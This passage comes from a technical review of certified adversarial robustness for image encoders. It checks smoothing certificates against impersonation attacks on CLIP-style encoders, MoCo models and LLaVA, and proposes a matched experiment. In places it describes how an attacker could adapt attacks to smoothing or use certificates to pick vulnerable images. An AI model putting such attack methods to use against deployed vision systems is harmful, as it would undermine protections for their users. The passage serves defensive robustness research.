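$$\cos\big(\hat{f}(x'), f(x)\big) \ge 2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \epsilon/\sigma\big) - 1$$

It holds when $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ is larger than ε/σ. With $S$ = 0.9 and ε = σ = 0.25, the calculation is the same as for the class with a 90% share. $\Phi(1.28 - 1)$ is 0.61, so the guaranteed similarity is 2 × 0.61 − 1, or 0.22. This is a weak guarantee, because a similarity of 0.22 means an angle of about 77 degrees. It also covers only very small attacks. A change of length 0.25 spread over a 224-by-224 image changes each pixel value by about a sixth of one level.

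The theorem compares the smoothed representation of the attacked image with the unsmoothed representation of the clean one, so the bound is below 1 even without an attack. With $S$ = 0.9 and ε = 0, it is 0.8.

The theorem requires the true value of $S$, but Xia and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 noisy copies. They describe using a lower confidence limit for randomized smoothing, their comparison method, but not for their own score. Applying Hoeffding's inequality at 99.9% confidence would lower a score of 0.9 to about 0.88 and the guaranteed similarity from 0.22 to 0.14. A tighter bound would probably reduce both by less.

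Most published encoders handle noise badly, so Xia and colleagues add two small networks, both trained without labels, and leave the encoder's weights unchanged. One network removes noise from the image before it enters the encoder, and the other corrects the representation afterwards. The table gives results for 2,500 images from 50 ImageNet classes, with σ = 0.5. The first two columns show the average radius within which the similarity is guaranteed to be at least 0.5.

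| Encoder | Average radius, original | Average radius, with added networks | Similarity above 0.5 certified at radius 0.5 | Correct class certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% | 72.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% | 81.3% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% | 71.3% |

The certificates are almost useless without the added networks. Adding them makes the class certificates about as good as those from randomized smoothing on the same encoders, with average radii of 0.82 and 0.83 for CLIP. The class is easier to certify than the representation because a representation can move a long way without crossing a decision boundary.

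How far it can move depends on the task. When Xia and colleagues tested CLIP on matching photographs to captions, they could certify the correct top caption for only 3.6% of images at the same noise level and radius. Many captions describe similar scenes, so the second-best caption often scores almost as high as the best. The same encoder, released with the same representation certificates, could therefore give users strong protection on one task and almost none on another.

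### Targeted attacks beyond the certified radius

Xia and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on LLaVA with budgets of 16 and 32 levels out of 255, but these were ordinary attack tests, and the theorem guarantees none of the results. On a 224-by-224 image, a change of 16 levels can have a length of 24, while nearly all their certified radii for representations were below 1. They also used only 8 noisy copies per image, which raised LLaVA's running time from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds.

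The table shows how often FOA-Attack made LLaVA name the target's class. The attacker had full access to the encoder and the added networks. FARE and TeCoA are the adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders from earlier.

| Encoder in LLaVA | 16 levels, plain | 16 levels, smoothed | 32 levels, plain | 32 levels, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 81.0% | 0.2% | 78.6% | 24.2% |
| FARE | 39.8% | 1.0% | 64.2% | 19.2% |
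| TeCoA | 20.0% | 0.8% | 29.6% | 9.6% |

FARE almost always stopped the exact-sentence attack in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, but this attack, which matches representations, fooled the same kind of system in about 40% of cases. Its budget was four times the largest one used to train FARE, so the two tests differ in more than the attacker's goal.

Smoothing did far better than adversarial fine-tuning at 16 levels. It is less clear whether it would do as well against an attack designed for it, because Xia and colleagues ran the attacks in their original configurations. An attacker who knows that the system adds noise can average the gradient over many noisy copies at each step. Protection can also fade quickly outside the certified range, as the jump from 0.2% to 24.2% at 32 levels shows.

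### When a certificate excludes impersonation

None of these papers states a condition for ruling out an impersonation attack, but one follows from the bounds on movement. Suppose that $F$ is the smoothed encoder, $x$ a cat photograph and $t$ a dog photograph, and that their representations are a distance $D$ apart. Suppose also that a certificate limits the movement of the cat's representation to $r$. By the triangle inequality, every permitted attack leaves the cat at least this far from the dog:

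$$d\big(F(x'), F(t)\big) \ge D - r$$

If $D$ is 10 and $r$ is 6, at least 4 remains. That rules out a perfect match, but an attack can succeed without one.

For a linear probe, let $m$ be the lead of "cat" over "dog" on the clean cat's smoothed representation. By the bound on score gaps from earlier sections, the attacked cat can't get the label "dog" if:

$$m > \|w_{cat} - w_{dog}\| \; r$$

If the lead is 2 and the weight difference has norm 0.5, as in an earlier example, $r$ must be below 4. With center smoothing's factor of 3, $\hat{R}$ must be below 1.33. In the example with ε = σ = 0.25, about 87% of the noisy cats would have to lie within 1.33 of their centre, even though the dog is 10 away.

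The condition concerns only the two classes involved, so the attacked cat image might still be classified as a fox. If the inequality holds for every class other than "cat", the label can't change.

A publisher can't check this condition without the classifier. Knowing that $r$ is smaller than $D$ isn't enough. If the probe labels the dog photograph correctly, the boundary is at most $D$ from the cat, but it may be much closer. Image search is an exception because it returns the stored image with the nearest representation. The boundary is then halfway between the cat's and dog's representations, so the attacked cat stays closer to its own original than to the dog whenever $r$ is less than $D/2$, which a publisher could check for any pair of images.

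With feature-space smoothing, the corresponding condition uses angles. For a classifier that picks the class vector with the highest cosine similarity, Xia and colleagues derived the similarity that the attacked representation must keep to the clean one:

$$\gamma = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(a_{cat} - a_{dog})^2}{2(1 - \rho)}}$$

Here $a_{cat}$ and $a_{dog}$ are the clean cat's similarities to the two class vectors, and ρ is the similarity between those vectors. If these values are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the guaranteed similarity must be above 0.92, which is far higher than the 0.22 guaranteed in the worked example.

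These guarantees apply only if the deployed system uses the smoothed encoder. A developer who downloads the original weights and runs them once per image gets no protection from a certificate for the smoothed version. The developer must also measure the classifier's lead on smoothed representations. The first two conditions require a true distance, such as Euclidean distance, and the attack must stay within the certified length.

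Within those limits, and apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate, the guarantee holds no matter how many attack steps, target photographs or repeated attempts an attacker uses. An operator doesn't have the clean original to certify, but can apply randomized smoothing to the received image. If the system certifies the label "dog" with radius $R$, the smoothed classifier also labels every image within that distance "dog". So if an unaltered cat photograph lies within that distance, the classifier already mislabels it.

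## Whether certified robustness predicts the impersonation rate

Petrov and Kwiatkowska's data only weakly support the idea that attacks succeed less often against encoders with better certificates, and MoCo v3 is a clear counterexample. Fine-tuning MoCo v2 on attacked images greatly improved its certificates but did little to stop long impersonation attacks. The paper's abstract puts a threefold gain in certified accuracy next to the halved impersonation rate, as if each supported the other.

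### Better certificates for both encoders

Petrov and Kwiatkowska computed their class certificates using randomized smoothing with a noise level σ of 0.25. They tested 200 ImageNet photographs, with 100,000 noisy copies of each. They report the average certified radius as a percentage, so 56.31% presumably means a radius of 0.5631.

| | Original | TAR | UNTAR | L-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, average certified radius | 56.31% | 73.00% | 75.20% | 77.55% |
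| MoCo v2, impersonation rate, 50 steps | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| MoCo v3, average certified radius | 13.2% | 31.4% | 30.6% | 38.5% |
| MoCo v3, impersonation rate, 50 steps | 90.2% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |

For MoCo v2, the average radius grew by 30% to 38%. The threefold gain is in certified accuracy at a radius of 0.935, the share of photographs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate at least that large. With 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph and σ = 0.25, the largest radius the test could certify is about 0.95, and a photograph reaches 0.935 only if at most one of its copies gets a different label. The tripling therefore concerns photographs whose labels almost never change under noise. There may be few of these. In a sample of 200, for example, a rise from 5% to 15% would mean 20 more photographs.

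Petrov and Kwiatkowska leave misclassified images out of these averages, although the usual definition counts them as zero. The average they print for L-PGD, 0.7755, confirms this. L-PGD's probe classified 57.2% of clean images correctly, so with errors counted as zero the average could hardly exceed 0.572 × 0.95, or 0.54. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual definition and lists values from 0.476 to 0.532 for ImageNet classifiers at the same noise level.

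The fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 had higher certified accuracy than the original at every radius. The usual average certified radius is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it must have risen too. MoCo v2's improvement therefore isn't a result of averaging only over correct answers, which can make an encoder look better when it fails on difficult images because those images are excluded.

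Petrov and Kwiatkowska also applied center smoothing, which bounds how far a representation can move. The fine-tuned versions of both encoders again did better than the originals. The paper is unclear about which photographs were tested. The graph captions describe certified robustness "on PASS", the varied collection without people, but the appendix specifies "the same 200 samples from the ImageNet test set". Both may be partly right, since the random pairs that set the percentile scale came from PASS and the tested images could still be from ImageNet. Such a mixture would affect all the encoders and probably wouldn't change their order much. A bigger problem is that the listed settings omit the size of the input change that these certificates cover, so we can rank the encoders but can't tell which attacks the certificates exclude.

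Fine-tuning MoCo v3 more than doubled its average certified radius, but impersonation became more frequent. Of the four versions, L-PGD had the largest radius, nearly three times the original's, although the original was the safest against impersonation.

### Seven encoders compared

Encoders also differ for reasons other than fine-tuning. The study includes seven encoders based on ResNet-50 that had not been trained on attacked images, so we can check whether those with larger certified radii had lower impersonation rates. In the table, rank 1 means the lowest impersonation rate.

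| Encoder | Average certified radius | Rank, 3 steps | Rank, 10 steps | Rank, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDIM | 68.3% | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| SimSiam | 61.7% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| MoCo v2 | 56.3% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MoCo, non-semantic negatives | 54.7% | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| PixPro | 54.1% | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| SimCLR | 54.0% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 38.9% | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Petrov and Kwiatkowska don't report a correlation, but anyone can calculate one from their extended results. If $d$ is the difference between an encoder's rank by radius and its rank by impersonation rate, the rank correlation for seven encoders is:

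$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{7\,(7^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{56}$$

The squared differences add up to 20 at 3 steps, 20 at 10 steps and 44 at 50 steps. The correlation between a larger radius and a lower impersonation rate is therefore about 0.64 for the 3-step and 10-step attacks and about 0.21 for the 50-step attack.

Seven encoders are too few for a firm conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.64 or more would occur about 7% of the time. The 50-step correlation depends almost entirely on AMDIM, which has the largest certified radius and the highest impersonation rate. Without AMDIM, it would be 0.94. There is no good reason to exclude AMDIM, but we can conclude little about encoders in general from a result that one encoder can change this much.

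The order of the radii is uncertain too. Four of the seven lie between 54.0% and 56.3%, and with 200 photographs the sampling error is probably two or three points. The averaging rule matters as well. If we approximate the usual average by multiplying each radius by the encoder's accuracy on clean images, the correlations become 0.93 at 3 steps, 0.68 at 10 and −0.04 at 50. (This is rough, because the accuracy on noisy images would be the right multiplier.)

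Either way, the radius predicts the impersonation rate better for short attacks than for long ones. But when we add the two transformers, MAE and MoCo v3, even the correlation for short attacks disappears. With the printed radii, the correlation across all nine encoders is about zero at 3 and 10 steps and 0.28 at 50. MoCo v3 has by far the smallest radius of the nine, yet its printed impersonation rate at 3 steps is among the lowest.

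### The attacks are far larger than the certified changes

The certificates cover changes up to a given Euclidean length. The impersonation test's budget of 0.10 per pixel value allows changes of length up to 38.8, about 41 times the radius of 0.935. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, a change of length 0.935 would move each value by only 0.0024, or 0.6 of a level out of 255, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The smallest uniform change such a file can store, one level per value, lies outside every class certificate in the study. If each altered value moved by the full 0.10, a change of length 0.935 would cover only 87 of the 150,528 values.

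U-PGD's random start already puts it outside the certified region. With a budget of 0.10, the start has a typical length of about 22, and a single step of 0.01 can add as much as 3.9. The attacks' success in the cat-and-dog test therefore doesn't contradict the certificates.

More noise would help only a little. In Sun and colleagues' comparison at σ = 1, the best methods certified 17% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 3.5. That radius corresponds to a uniform change of about 2.3 levels, compared with 25.5 levels in the impersonation test. The smoothed classifiers also classified only about 40% to 44% of photographs correctly.

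Even a small certified radius could help predict what happens further away. Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear classifier with two classes, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary, apart from sampling error, so an image with twice the radius needs twice the change to cross it. A deep encoder isn't linear, so its behaviour within a distance of 1 needn't resemble its behaviour at 20 or 30.

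Some evidence suggests that certified and empirical robustness can improve together. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) compares certified accuracy under a Euclidean limit with accuracy under real attacks that have a per-pixel limit, and notes this mismatch. For HyCAS, the defence it proposes, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 improved both kinds of accuracy for large changes to the input. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 2 rose from 5.4% to 24.8%. But this result comes from changing one setting of one defence, and it concerns accuracy, not impersonation.

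### A different classifier, any class, and an average

Suppose someone removed the difference in scale. The certified results and the impersonation rates would still describe different things.

The first difference is that Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained a separate linear probe for each test. For the certificates, they trained a probe on images with added noise and took a vote of its predictions on noisy copies of each image. For the impersonation test, they trained a probe on clean images and ran it once per image. The certificates don't apply to this second system.

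This difference may also help to explain why fine-tuning improved the certificates so much. Each training attack begins by adding random noise to the image, so the fine-tuned encoders were trained on noisy images. If the training attacks were short, most of the change in those images may have been noise. An encoder could then learn to ignore noise, which would enlarge its certificates, without getting much better at resisting a long attack aimed at a particular target. That would fit the results for both MoCo encoders. Ten passes of fine-tuning with random noise and no attack would test this explanation. If it is right, much of the gain in certified radius should remain.

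Class certificates also guard against every change of class, while an impersonator needs one particular class. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of a cat photograph's noisy copies "cat", 30% "fox" and 0.1% "dog". Cohen and colleagues' program, which Petrov and Kwiatkowska used, treats the other 40% as if they all belonged to a single rival class. With σ = 0.25, it certifies a radius of 0.06. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that using the runner-up's actual share gives a larger radius, which here is about 0.10. For impersonation, we can put the target's share in the same formula:

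$$R_{dog} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_{cat}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{dog})\big)$$

The result is 0.42, so no change shorter than that can make "dog" overtake "cat". If "dog" had the whole 40% instead, the radius would be 0.06. Both photographs would have the same certified radius in the study, although the second would be much more vulnerable to an attacker who wants the label "dog".

The third difference is that an average can hide vulnerable images. Sun and colleagues show that the images easiest for the classifier dominate the average certified radius. Raising the share of correctly labelled noisy copies from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to an image's radius as raising it from 0% to 76%. They exploited this by concentrating training on easy images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, their classifier had an average radius of 0.760, compared with 0.562 for ordinary training on noisy images, but its accuracy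 without an attack was 59.3%, compared with 68.7%. A cat photograph close to the boundary with "dog" is useful to an impersonator but adds almost nothing to the average. Instead of the average radius, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting how the share of correctly labelled noisy copies is distributed across all images.

The sample makes this problem worse. ImageNet has so few cat classes that a representative set of 200 photographs would contain about one cat. The average is therefore very weak evidence about cats, and the attacker chooses which photograph to alter. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, adds that certificates can guide an attack, which makes them a poor measure of the effort an attacker needs. Against a public encoder, for example, an attacker could train their own probe, certify many cat photographs and start from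 the one with the smallest radius.

### A closer comparison on other encoders

Xia and colleagues removed two of the mismatches in their test of feature-space smoothing by attacking the same smoothed encoders they had certified and measuring both results in Euclidean length. The table shows results for APGD, the stronger of their two untargeted attacks, run with full access to the encoders. An image "holds" if the cosine similarity between its representation and the original's stays above 0.5. All results use σ = 0.5 and the added networks that correct for noise.

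| Encoder | Average certified radius | Certified to hold at 0.5 | Held under attack, length 0.5 | Length 2 | Length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.514 | 56.4% | 100% | 97.0% | 45.8% |
| CLIP | 0.455 | 37.2% | 100% | 98.0% | 58.2% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.363 | 22.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 5.0% |

EVA-CLIP was the weakest of the three both by certified radius and under attack. SigLIP 2 ranked above CLIP by certified radius, but CLIP resisted attacks with changes of length 4 more often. Even with matching units and the same encoder, certified radius was a rough guide that could miss a moderate difference.

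The certificates were also very conservative. For CLIP, they covered 37.2% of images at a perturbation length of 0.5, where the attack succeeded on none. At a length of 4, nearly nine times CLIP's average certified radius, the attack still failed on more than half the images. A stronger attack could lower the values in the last three columns, so part of this gap may come from weaknesses in the attack. Because the attack was untargeted, the comparison is only indirect evidence about impersonation.

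### How a matched test would work

To find out whether certificates predict impersonation, an experiment would have to certify and attack the same classifier, on the same photographs, with the same measure of size. It could run as follows:

1. Build a smoothed classifier on each encoder, with a probe trained on noisy images, and use it for both the certificates and the attacks.
2. Choose about 1,000 pairs of cats and dogs that every one of these classifiers labels correctly, so that all the encoders face the same pictures.
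3. For each cat, certify the radius within which no dog class can win, using the formula above with the combined share of all dog classes. Do the same for each dog with the cat classes.
4. Attack each photograph with targeted U-PGD, using only the encoder but limiting the Euclidean length of the change. At each step, average the gradient over many noisy copies, so that the attack takes the smoothing into account.
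5. Repeat the attack with lengths from 0.25 to 40, adding steps until the success rate stops rising, and record the shortest length at which each impersonation succeeds.
6. Compare this length with the certified radius, pair by pair.

Almost no attack should succeed inside the certified radius. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but more than a few successes would point to a mistake in the program. Attacks outside the radius are more useful because they can show whether pairs with larger radii need larger changes. Cohen and colleagues ran a related check on their smoothed ImageNet classifier, setting the attack's limit in proportion to each image's certified radius, but they didn't measure impersonation.

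Comparing pairs within one encoder gives far more data than comparing encoders, because there are 1,000 pairs and only seven encoders. Even if the true correlation across encoders were 0.5, an experiment would need about 30 encoders to have a good chance of detecting it. At the speed Cohen and colleagues report for a ResNet-50, certifying one photograph from each of 1,000 pairs would take about 30 hours per encoder on one graphics card, and certifying both photographs would take twice as long.

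The same pairs should then be tested with the original attack, using a per-pixel limit, a plain encoder and a clean probe. If certified radius predicted success in the matched test but not in this one, the differences in scale and classifier would explain the discrepancy. If it predicted success in neither, the certificates would be a poor guide to impersonation even under the most favorable conditions. Including the original and fine-tuned versions of MoCo v3 would show whether its larger certificates bring any protection when the deployed classifier uses smoothing.
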